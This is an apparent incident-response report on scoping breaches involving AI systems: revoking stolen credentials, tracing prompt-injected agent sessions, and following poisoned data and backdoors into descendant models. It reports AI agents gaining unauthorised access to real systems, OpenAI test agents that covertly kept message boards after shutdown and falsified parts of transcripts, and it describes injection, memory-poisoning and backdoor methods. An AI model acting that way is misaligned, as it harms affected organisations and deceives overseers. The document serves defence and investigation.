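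Users had little time to act. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. That would be at about 16:10 UTC, less than two hours after the last image was taken down. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, including automated ones by mirrors and build systems. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

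Pip is itself a Python program, so running it to install a clean version would start the malicious code again. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files first. For the same reason, users should create replacement keys on a different machine and put them on the repaired one only when they are sure it is clean. On Linux and macOS the package also installed a backdoor, so rebuilding the machine is safer than deleting files.

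### The Drift case and a scope that kept widening

In August 2025, thieves used delegated access held by a supplier, Salesloft, to reach many companies at once. Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, answers visitors on companies' websites. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

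Google's Threat Intelligence Group described the theft on 26 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Between 8 August and at least 18 August, the attacker used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched that data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. At that stage, Salesloft said in its notice that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

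Two days later, Google updated its notice to say that the compromise extended to other connections. The attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. In September, Salesloft published findings from the security firm Mandiant that dated the start of the incident months earlier. An intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and stole customers' tokens from it.

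| Notice | Connections considered at risk | Earliest known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Salesloft, 26 August | Salesforce | 8 August |
| Google, 28 August | Every service connected to Drift | 8 August |
| Salesloft, September | Every service connected to Drift | March |

The email access took place only a day after the first known Salesforce theft, so the second Google notice was broader because investigators had found more of the attack, not because it had spread since the first notice. The first estimate seems to have been based on the tokens that the attacker was known to have misused. If responders had instead listed every credential that Drift held, they would have counted the email tokens as exposed from the start. A customer who relied on the first notice could have left those tokens in use for another two days, believing it had no reason to check.

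Customers also had to search their own data for exposed credentials. If an employee had pasted a cloud key into a Salesforce support ticket, revoking Drift's token would not have protected the cloud account. The customer would have had to trace that key's use separately, starting from when the attacker exported the ticket.

### Tracing each token or revoking them all

Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM had traced every token it believed the attacker could have accessed, but was still revoking every token for every internal system and supplier. Investigators use tracing to learn what happened, and revoking every token protects against mistakes in the tracing.

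| | Tracing individual tokens | Revoking every token |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Investigators' time and access to good logs | Replacement work for every team, and possible outages |
| Speed | Days or weeks, with some stolen tokens still working | Minutes for the most powerful tokens, often days for the rest |
| Risk of missing one | High if logs are incomplete or the attacker used several identities | Lower, but a token missing from the inventory survives |
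| Information about past misuse | Yes | No |

Tracing has to be extremely accurate before an organisation can safely rely on it alone, because a small chance of missing each stolen token adds up. Suppose an attacker took 40 of an organisation's 400 tokens, and investigators have a 2% chance of overlooking each stolen one. If their errors are independent, the chance that they overlook at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If they instead revoke all 400, working from the issuing services' own lists, and the chance of missing any given token falls to 0.2%, the chance that at least one stolen token stays valid is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 8%. These error rates are invented, and real errors tend to come in groups, because investigators who forget a system miss all of its tokens at once.

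The main argument against revoking everything is disruption. LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. On 23 October, it expected to be able to publish releases safely again by the end of that day. Railway paused all deployments while it investigated, according to Heaton. A hospital or payment company might not be able to accept two days of such disruption. Replacing hundreds of keys in a hurry can also break services in ways that look like further attacks, and it may alert a hidden intruder, as any early reset may.

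Revoking everything is better when the attacker held a credential that could read or create others, as the owner's token could. In that case, listing the stolen tokens requires logs of everything the attacker did with that credential, which few organisations have. Tracing alone is reasonable for a narrower loss, such as one read-only token for a single dataset with a complete access log, but the team should still revoke that token immediately.

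An organisation that cannot revoke everything at once should start with accounts and tokens that control other credentials. If LiteLLM had replaced its model providers' keys while the owner's token still worked, the attacker could have run the build system again and collected the new keys. Removing people from the GitHub organisation avoided part of this problem, because a token that depends on a person's membership loses its access even if nobody knows it was stolen. Credentials that belong to a repository or an installed application would still work after the removals, so they need to be handled separately.

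Even after a mass revocation, investigators still have to check every system that the tokens could have opened, because an attacker may have used them before they were revoked.

### Confirming that a revocation worked

Staff at LiteLLM had removed the master key from public view, and it was on a list of keys to revoke. Anyone who checked only whether the file was gone would have struggled to tell whether the key had been revoked. Zeabur made a similar mistake. Heaton reports that it replaced credentials after a breach in August 2026 but missed its administrators' tokens, which had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. The October intruder got in with leaked internal credentials.

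The most direct way to check that an old credential no longer works is to try it. A responder uses it from a safe machine to make a harmless request that used to succeed, and checks that the service refuses. The test should cover each kind of permission, because a token may lose some and keep others, as one type of Hugging Face token did during Lasso's research. The responder should also check the service's list of active credentials, because the service may have refused the request for another reason, such as a rule that blocks the test machine's address.

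Revoking one credential can leave others that came from it still working.

| Credential revoked | What may still work | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Open sessions and tokens that the user granted to applications | End all sessions and review the connected applications |
| OAuth access token | The refresh token, which can obtain a new one | Withdraw the application's authorisation and try to refresh |
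| Cloud access key | Temporary credentials that the thief obtained with it | End active sessions, or wait until they expire |
| Administrator's token | New users, keys or build steps that the thief created | Compare the current settings with a copy from before the theft |
| Signing key | Files signed with the old key, wherever users still trust it | Tell users to remove the old key |

In the last case, people outside the organisation need to act. On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images, and it later published the new key's fingerprint so that users could recognise it. LiteLLM says it switched in November to a signing method that doesn't rely on a stored key, which leaves no such key for a thief to copy.

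For each credential, the team should record when it was first exposed, who revoked it and when, and whether a test confirmed that it no longer works. The entry stays open until a test confirms this, even if a replacement key is already in use. The team should also keep logging attempts to use the old credentials. A rejected attempt from an unfamiliar address is good evidence that someone stole that credential, and responders can search other systems for the same address. If a request succeeds after the recorded time of revocation, they have to extend the exposure window and recheck everything the credential could reach.

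## Reconstructing what a compromised AI agent read, changed and did

An attacker can misuse an AI agent's credentials without stealing them. Agents read emails, web pages and documents, and a hidden instruction in any of these can redirect an agent that already has access to a mailbox or a customer database. Because the agent's logins look normal, responders have to start from the text it read and trace what it did next.

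An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that works toward a goal over many steps with little human involvement, using tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results together as text, and may follow instructions hidden in a document as though they came from the user.

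Hostile instructions saved in an agent's memory or a retrieval store can outlast the session (a single conversation or run) in which the agent first read them. Software adds relevant notes from the agent's memory to its later prompts. A retrieval store usually keeps its documents as short passages, each with an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Software compares embeddings to find the passages closest in meaning to a new question. If several agents share a store, one hostile entry can reach all of them.

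### What a compromised agent can affect

The assets affected by a prompt injection can include conversations in which the agent disclosed private data, memories it stored, documents it edited, and outside actions such as emails and payments. The machines themselves may be unaffected, whereas an ordinary intrusion mainly affects machines, accounts and files. Investigators should also trace any credentials the agent could read, and take extra care with conversations if the organisation later trains models on them.

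*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent incident as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on other systems. An investigator who has only the first prompt and the final answer is missing most of that sequence.

A session is exposed if the agent read the hostile text during it, and affected if evidence shows that the text influenced what the agent did or wrote. Reading does not always lead to action. CoSAI summarises experiments with an attack called AgentPoison, in which three agents retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded at least 63% of the time.

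### Following hostile text from session to session

1. Find the hostile text and every copy of it.
2. Find every session that read it.
3. List the tool calls that each session made afterwards.
4. List what those calls wrote, sent or deleted.
5. Find later sessions and other agents that read those writes, and repeat from step 3.

The search often begins with a strange action, such as an email nobody asked for, and responders read back through that session's inputs to find the cause. CoSAI's prompt-injection playbook separates three routes for malicious instructions: the user's input, retrieved content and the agent's own configuration. The route gives an early indication of how many sessions were exposed. A message in one user's chat may reach only that session, whereas a document in a retrieval store can reach anyone who asks a related question. An instruction in the configuration reaches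 every session after the change. Responders should save the malicious text as soon as they find it, because its source may be a web page that can change.

For the second step, responders need a list of sessions that does not depend on anyone's sense of which are suspicious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Investigators had to find a few harmful sessions among a great many, as they would after a prompt injection, although these incidents did not involve one.

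Anthropic later explained that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of individual sessions) in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It had relied on a search by an AI agent, but the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search was complete. A search with only a 70% chance of detecting each such incident would still have a 24% chance of finding all four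 (0.7⁴).

The third step covers only calls the agent made after reading the hostile text. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the clocks of connected systems may disagree, so numbered steps within a session are a safer guide to the order of calls than timestamps from different servers. The list should include calls that only read data, since the agent may have disclosed that data in its next answer. If the agent gave part of the job to another agent, responders need that agent's calls too.

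The fourth step covers files, database records, memory notes, permission changes, messages and payments. Responders should check entries made by the agent as well as those made by unfamiliar accounts. In a memory attack that CoSAI describes, an attacker with ordinary user access asks harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to write the malicious record itself, as it would any other note.

The fifth step is easy to omit, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows why it matters. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing, and they had been leaving messages for one another in a shared software repository. OpenAI took the compromised repository service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. By 8 July, agents had started another message board using folder names, which a search of file contents would have missed.

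On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. A search limited to the model that did the original damage would have missed these agents.

### An example with 67 sessions

A hypothetical company has a support agent that searches past tickets, keeps notes in memory, updates customer records and sends email. A billing agent shares its memory and can issue refunds. On 2 March, someone submits a ticket with a hidden instruction to email account details to an outside address and save the instruction as a note. On 9 March, a customer complains about a leak. The two agents have run 6,000 sessions in the meantime.

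The team finds the ticket and a copy that an employee pasted into a help article. Retrieval logs show that 40 sessions read one or the other. The agent made 90 tool calls in those sessions, 28 of them before it read the text, which leaves 62 to examine.

| Round | Material to trace | Sessions that read it | Later tool calls | Writes and outside actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ticket, 1 copy | 40 | 62 | 5 emails, 4 record changes, 3 memory notes |
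| 2 | 4 changed records, 3 notes | 25 more | 30 | 3 refunds, 1 memory note |
| 3 | 1 note | 2 more | 3 | None |
| Total | 10 items | 67 | 95 | 16 |

If the team had stopped after the first round and deleted the ticket and its copy, it would have missed 27 sessions and three refunds, and the agents would have kept reading the four notes.

The five emails and four notes match the hidden instruction, so the sessions that produced them are affected. The record changes and refunds may be ordinary work that the agent happened to do after reading the ticket, so the team has to compare each one with what the customer asked for. Of the 25 sessions in the second round, 19 had read a note and the other 6 had read only a changed record. If all four record changes prove legitimate, the team can remove those 6 sessions from the list, leaving 61.

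### Summaries, embeddings and other derived records

Deleting a hostile document does not delete what software and agents have already made from it. In CoSAI's sample playbook for a poisoned retrieval store, responders remove the suspicious item from the search index, have a person review its tags, then regenerate the embeddings and refresh the index. Without regenerated embeddings, the search would still use those computed from the altered version. The attack in this playbook changes only an item's tags, so responders have to compare the tags as well as the text with an earlier copy.

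In the playbook for poisoned memory, responders suspend access to the affected part of memory and give analysts a snapshot of it, trace logs and the suspected queries. The analysts compare the suspect entry with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel it. They also reset or retrain the agent if the attack affected its planning. A third playbook covers both kinds of store. None of the three has an explicit step for finding sessions that had already read a poisoned entry or summaries made from it, although under the third, analysts receive the retrieval records they would need to find them.

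Responders can add that step if each derived record keeps a link to its source.

| Derived record | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Passages and their embeddings | Search the store for the source document's identifier and version |
| Exact copies | Search for digests or distinctive phrases |
| Summaries and memory notes | List everything written by sessions that read the source |
| Saved answers that the system reuses | List those created during the same sessions |

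Summaries are the hardest to find, because they may share no phrase with the original. Suppose the company in the example also produces a weekly summary of complaints, and the job that writes it read the hostile ticket. Responders could miss the summary if they searched for the ticket's wording, but they could find it from a record of the job's inputs. Without that record, they can search for passages whose embeddings are similar to the ticket's. This finds reworded copies, but a summary of 200 tickets may not be close in meaning to any one of them, so the lack of a match doesn't show that the summary is unaffected.

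The team should copy the agent's whole memory store before cleaning it, including the date of each entry and the session that wrote it, because rebuilding an index can replace those dates. Ordinary performance tests can't replace tracing these entries, since an agent with a poisoned memory could easily pass the tests. According to CoSAI, the AgentPoison attack lowered accuracy on harmless questions by no more than 1%.

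### The logs this search needs

The table lists seven of the log fields that CoSAI considers essential, plus memory reads and writes, which CoSAI does not list separately. A memory note saved through a tool would appear among the tool calls, but one that the software saves automatically might not.

| Field | Question it answers | Result in the example if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whose permissions did the agent use? | The team cannot tell which customers' data each session could open |
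| Prompt | What did the user ask for? | The team cannot judge whether the refunds were legitimate |
| Output | What did the agent write in reply? | Leaks in answers to customers go unnoticed |
| Model version | Which model was running? | The team cannot tell which sessions a later test applies to |
| Retrieved documents | Which sessions read the hostile text? | All 6,000 sessions are exposed |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do? | The team has to search email, database and payment systems for the 16 writes |
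| Trace and session identifiers | Which events belong together? | The team cannot separate the 95 calls from the rest of the week's activity |
| Memory reads and writes | Which later sessions read the agent's notes? | The search misses 21 sessions |

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also recommends logging whether a person approved each tool call and how much data the call returned. Logging the amount is useful when the data itself is too sensitive to store. If a query that normally returns one customer record returned 10,000, the team knows that the agent read far more than its task required.

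Responders also need to know what a product's log leaves out. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft's unified audit log records only metadata about its Copilot assistant, so investigators have to get the text of prompts and answers from a separate tool. Searching only the audit log for a hostile phrase will find nothing, even if Copilot read it.

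A log can also omit events that it should contain. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot could summarise a file without the file appearing in the audit log. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that some requests produced only an empty log entry, and that Microsoft fixed the fault in August without telling customers. Pistachio found that the omission could happen by chance, and that another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes no specific case of harm. Even so, a company investigating that period cannot conclude that Copilot did not open a file just because the log does not name it.

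Logs of configuration changes can have similar gaps. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents did not record certain administrative actions concerning agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication. If someone made an agent public during those weeks, responders would need another source, such as a saved copy of its settings, to find out when.

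### What replays and stored outputs can establish

When the logs are incomplete, responders may want to give the agent the same prompt again and watch what it does. The replay may differ from the original run because a model's output varies from run to run, and because the agent's memory, retrieval store, instructions or the web pages it read may have changed. Replays also need an isolated environment so that the agent does not send real emails. The simulated tools in that environment may return different results from the originals, which changes what the model reads next.

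Repeating the replay helps only partly. If an agent follows a hostile instruction in 20% of runs, five replays would all look harmless about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and it would take 14 to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the team could only estimate how often the agent follows the instruction, not determine what it did in the original session.

Anthropic's investigation included an example of this difference. One of its internal research models stopped attacking a real organisation after concluding that the target was not a simulation. The model continued the attack in most runs when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript. An investigator without the original record would probably have concluded that the model had continued the attack.

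Stored outputs are better evidence of the original event, but they show only what the model produced. If an output contains a command to delete a file, the responder still needs the tool's response or the file system's log to confirm that the file was deleted. A final message telling the user that the task is complete is even weaker evidence, because the model may be wrong.

The reasoning text that many models produce before acting can help responders find the passage that influenced an agent, but it does not reliably show why the agent acted. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Responders scoping an incident are safer classifying a session by the agent's actions and using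 the reasoning text only as a lead.

Transcripts can also be incomplete or partly false. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. A small fraction of the agents' activity was also missing from the data. Because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their findings on how the attack developed are strong, but they could not provide a complete list of what every agent had done.

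Responders can reduce this problem by comparing transcripts with logs that the agent could not alter, such as those kept by the email server or the network. If an email appears in the server's log but not in the transcript, the transcript is incomplete or false, and responders should recheck every session they cleared using transcripts alone.

### A proposed standard for reporting agent incidents

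Pustozerova and colleagues found no existing standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, and proposed 17 elements for such reports. Several would fill gaps in the logs described above, including all data the agent read and changed, every message between agents, and the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that began the task. The chain matters because an agent may act with a user's permissions in one call and under its own identity in the next.

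The proposal covers the autonomy, tools and arrangement of agents, both as designed and as they operated in the incident, so a single report would show what the agent could do and what it did.

The proposal is based on expert opinion. Two editors combined contributions from 23 specialists in universities and industry but did not test the 17 elements on a real incident, so it is unclear whether the elements would be enough to reconstruct one, or what recording them would cost. Pustozerova and colleagues also leave open which elements should be mandatory and how much activity before and after an incident an organisation needs to log.

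A log that contains the authentication tokens an agent used would give working credentials to anyone who could read it. Logging a digest of each token instead, or an identifier from the service that issued it, would let responders trace the token's use without that risk.

Logs may also be deleted too soon. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short when an attacker plants material gradually. The organisation can keep the record of who or what wrote each memory note for as long as the note is in use, and for the normal log retention period after that, as it would a lineage record.

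## Tracing altered data and models to everything built from them

Deleting a hostile note stops an agent from reading it again, but a model that has trained on the note keeps whatever it learned. Responders therefore have to trace altered data to every model trained on it, and an altered model to every model built from it.

### From altered records to saved checkpoints

In the earlier 15-asset example, an intruder altered dataset D1 on 4 May, and the company trained model M2 on it two days later. Suppose D1 holds 800,000 records. The team compares each record's digest with that of its 30 April copy and finds that 40 records have changed.

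The team then searches its other datasets for those 40 records. Engineers filter, translate and mix datasets, so the altered records may be in a file with a different name and digest. Comparing the digests of individual records finds exact copies. To find a translated or rewritten record, the team needs its identifier from D1, which processing scripts often drop.

Run records show which training runs used each dataset version. A run that read only a sample of an altered version usually still read some of the altered records. If a run drew a random 10% of D1, the chance that it drew none of the 40 altered records is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

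Training software saves checkpoints during a long run, and any checkpoint saved before the model trained on an altered record is free of that alteration. To find the last such checkpoint, responders need the order in which the run used its data. The model trains on one batch per step, so with batches of *b* records, it reaches the record at position *p* in step *p*/*b*, rounded up. Suppose M2 trained on D1 once, oldest records first, in batches of 100, and the software saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If the first altered record was at position 512,340, M2 trained on it at step 5,124. The team can clear the checkpoint from step 5,000, but the three later ones are exposed.

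Shuffling the records before training, which is common, makes this method much less useful. If *k* of *N* records are altered and the order is random, the first altered record appears on average at position (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). In D1 that is about position 19,500, which training reaches at step 196. Even the checkpoint from step 1,000 has only a (7/8)⁴⁰ chance of being clean, or about 0.5%. The method works better when training has separate stages. If the intruder altered only the fine-tuning data, the last checkpoint from before fine-tuning is clean, even if the team shuffled the data within each stage.

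Responders should use the order that the run logged. An order worked out afterwards from the settings may be wrong if the job crashed and restarted, or ran on a different number of machines.

The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published its training code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states, which are the running values that training software uses to adjust the weights. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) could therefore restart training from the halfway point and follow the original procedure exactly. A company with equivalent records could return to its last clean checkpoint and continue training on corrected data, while one that kept only the final weights would have to start again from the parent model.

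### User conversations that became training data

Some companies train models on conversations with their users, so hostile text from a live product can end up in a training dataset. In the support-agent example, the agent read a hostile ticket, or something derived from it, in 67 sessions. Suppose that on 1 April the company exports its March conversations for training. The team has to find out whether the export included those sessions, which of them the filters removed, and which dataset versions and training runs used the rest. One session may have become several training records, because each reply can serve as a separate example.

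Sessions in which the agent obeyed the hostile instruction need the most attention. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate the replies in its data, so a model trained on these sessions could learn the unwanted behaviour. Users' ratings also need tracing if they are used to select the replies the model learns from. An attacker with many accounts could push a model towards bad answers by rating those answers highly, without writing any suspicious text.

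Privacy measures often break the link between a conversation and a training record by removing the account and session identifiers. A company can preserve the link by keeping a separate, restricted table that pairs each training record with a keyed digest of its session identifier. Computing the digest requires a secret key, so an outsider cannot recreate it by guessing identifiers. Without such a table, responders can only search the dataset for distinctive phrases. They should also search old exports, because deleting a conversation from the product does not delete earlier copies.

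### How few altered records can matter

An incident may alter only a few training records, such as 40 in 800,000. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether such small numbers can affect a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

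The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples remained about as effective.

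Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would persist through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language faded slowly as they continued training on clean data, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command.

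| Poisoned share of pretraining data | Trigger | Successful requests, 4-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | An ordinary-looking file path | 92.7% |
| 0.1% | A rare string of characters | 10.5% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | A rare string of characters | 1.4% |

The last figure comes from a single training run, so it is much less certain than the others. At the 0.1% level, success rose with model size across the three sizes tested. The largest model was far smaller than current commercial models, and these results don't show how the trend continues at larger sizes.

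Neither study gives a number below which altered data is safe. The 250 documents taught one easy behaviour, and the 2,500 had only a weak effect on a harder one that also had to survive later training. Fine-tuning may require fewer altered examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier research in which tens of poisoned examples were enough, and the 40 records in D1 fall within that range. The number of altered records a team has found is also only a minimum, because the attacker may have planted others.

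A small share of altered records is a particularly poor reason to clear a model. Clean records do not contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model how to respond to it. Under some conditions they even strengthen the hidden behaviour, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* using a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers instructed one copy of the model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

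They offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Let *a* be how strongly the model associates German with the task of listing numbers, and *b* how strongly it associates German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so these examples require only that *a* + *b* = 1, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. The ordinary lists have the task but neither the name nor the German influence, so they require *a* = 0. That leaves *b* = 1, so the name alone now sets off the behaviour.

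This result means that a team testing suspect records on a spare model has to train that model on the same mixture as the real one. If the team fine-tunes it on the suspect records alone, it may show nothing unusual even when the records are harmful. The conditions for the effect are fairly narrow, however. The poisoned examples need a feature that the clean ones lack, and the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect on its own.

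### Working backwards from bad behaviour to the data

The first sign of altered data is often a model's bad answer. Researchers who study data attribution try to find the training records that caused such an answer. This is difficult because every record may have contributed a little to every answer, and a backdoor usually depends on a group of records whose separate effects are small.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first method for tracing a model's error to the poisoned training records that caused it. The method starts with one input that the model got wrong. It groups the training records by their effect on the model's weights, then estimates how the model would behave without each group. If the error would remain without a group, the method rules that group out. It repeats this until only the responsible records are left. On image and malware classifiers,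 over 98.4% of the records it identified were poisoned (precision), and it found 96.8% of the poisoned records (recall).

The main alternative at the time was the influence function, a formula that estimates how much each record contributed to an answer. When Shan and colleagues tried it on a small image dataset, both precision and recall were below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

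Their own method has since done badly on code-writing models, whose poisoned examples can look like ordinary programs. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested it against eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples. Their replacement, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It works in three steps:

1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in the bad output, ignoring details such as variable names.
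2. A search picks out the 500 training files that contain the most similar code.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it has the same flaw.

This takes about 47 seconds and $0.33 per bad output. Most tests used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and the method also worked with 8 million clean files. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision with a different method that examines the model's internal representations. Its search was easier because 5% of its 5,000 examples were poisoned.

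Only about a third of the files CodeTracer flagged in one test were poisoned, even though its published false alarm rate rounds to zero. It flagged nearly all of the 20 poisoned files, but also 40 of the 80,000 clean ones. A person could read the roughly 60 flagged files in an afternoon, and a company should have them reviewed before accusing a supplier of sabotage.

These methods have other limits when used to scope an incident. CodeTracer needs the complete fine-tuning dataset and assumes that the parent model was clean, so it cannot trace a fault inherited from a supplier. An attacker could also mislead it with a fabricated report of bad output, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports first. Shan and colleagues designed their method to find only the data behind the behaviour under investigation, so if two attackers poisoned the same dataset, investigating one attack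 would leave the other in place.

An incomplete search also undermines repairs. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) points out that even complete retraining can fail if the team removes only the poisoned records it has found, because the rest can teach the new model the same trigger. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, removing the files that CodeTracer identified cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less, so a nearly complete search may be enough in practice.

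Once responders have confirmed some of the altered records, they should look for the same records in other datasets and for other altered records from the same supplier. This is harder in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *UTrace* (2024) and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describe ways to trace a bad result to the participant responsible. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically need the updates saved during training, so a project that discarded those updates cannot start using the methods after an attack.

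### What descendant models inherit

When a model is affected, every model made from it is at least exposed. Whether a hidden behaviour survives depends partly on how the descendant was made, but experiments have shown that it can survive, or appear for the first time, in each common kind of descendant.

Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues put their agents through three stages of clean training after pretraining, and the backdoor with the file-path trigger worked on 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of requests after the first, second and third stages. It had rarely worked directly after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A team that tested only the pretrained parent could have cleared it, and the backdoor would then have appeared in the fine-tuned versions.

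Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the poisoning either. The poisoned versions of the largest pretrained models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, so a company can specialise one large model for many tasks without copying it. Clarke and colleagues trained their language models with LoRA, a common adapter method, and their work shows that an adapter can hold a backdoor while the base model stays clean. A server's log therefore has to record the digests of both files. If the base model is the altered part, every service that loads it is exposed, however carefully the service's owner trained the adapter.

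Merging combines the weights of several models, which can dilute a backdoor from any one of them. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that this hinders ordinary backdoor attacks, but that an attacker who plans for merging can compromise the merged model by contributing a single model. Responders should therefore treat a merged model as exposed if any of its parents is affected, even one with a small share in the merge.

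Developers design compression to preserve a model's behaviour, so it may also preserve a backdoor. Compression can also introduce a problem that was not visible before. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but harmfully once someone converts it to a compressed GGUF file.

A model trained on another model's outputs may be the hardest descendant to recognise, because the two need not share any files. Clarke and colleagues' number lists are an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait. Reading or filtering the data does not help, because it contains no visible sign of the trait.

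Cloud and colleagues found that this hidden transfer works only if teacher and student started from the same base model, so responders should first check models that trained on the affected model's outputs and share its base. A different base makes hidden transfer unlikely, but the student can still learn from anything openly harmful in the outputs.

| Descendant | A check that could wrongly clear it |
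|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Testing only the parent |
| Base model with an adapter | Comparing only the base model's digest |
| Merged model | Investigating only the first parent listed |
| Compressed copy | Testing only the full-precision original |
| Model trained on outputs | Reading the outputs for suspicious text |

Training on another model's outputs is probably common, since Adhikesaven and colleagues found far more links through training data than through weights.

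### Inferring a missing parent

If nobody recorded a model's parent, responders can compare its weights with those of the model they know to be affected. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, whereas models trained from different random starting values have essentially unrelated weights. A close match between corresponding layers is therefore strong evidence of common descent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed a statistical test based on this idea in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They applied it to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair.

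A match between two models' weights does not show which model came first. Two models derived from the same parent also match, and if someone poisoned one after they separated, the other is unaffected. Responders need dates, or a comparison with the parent, to tell these cases apart. Comparing weights also cannot find a model that was trained on the affected model's outputs but started from different weights.

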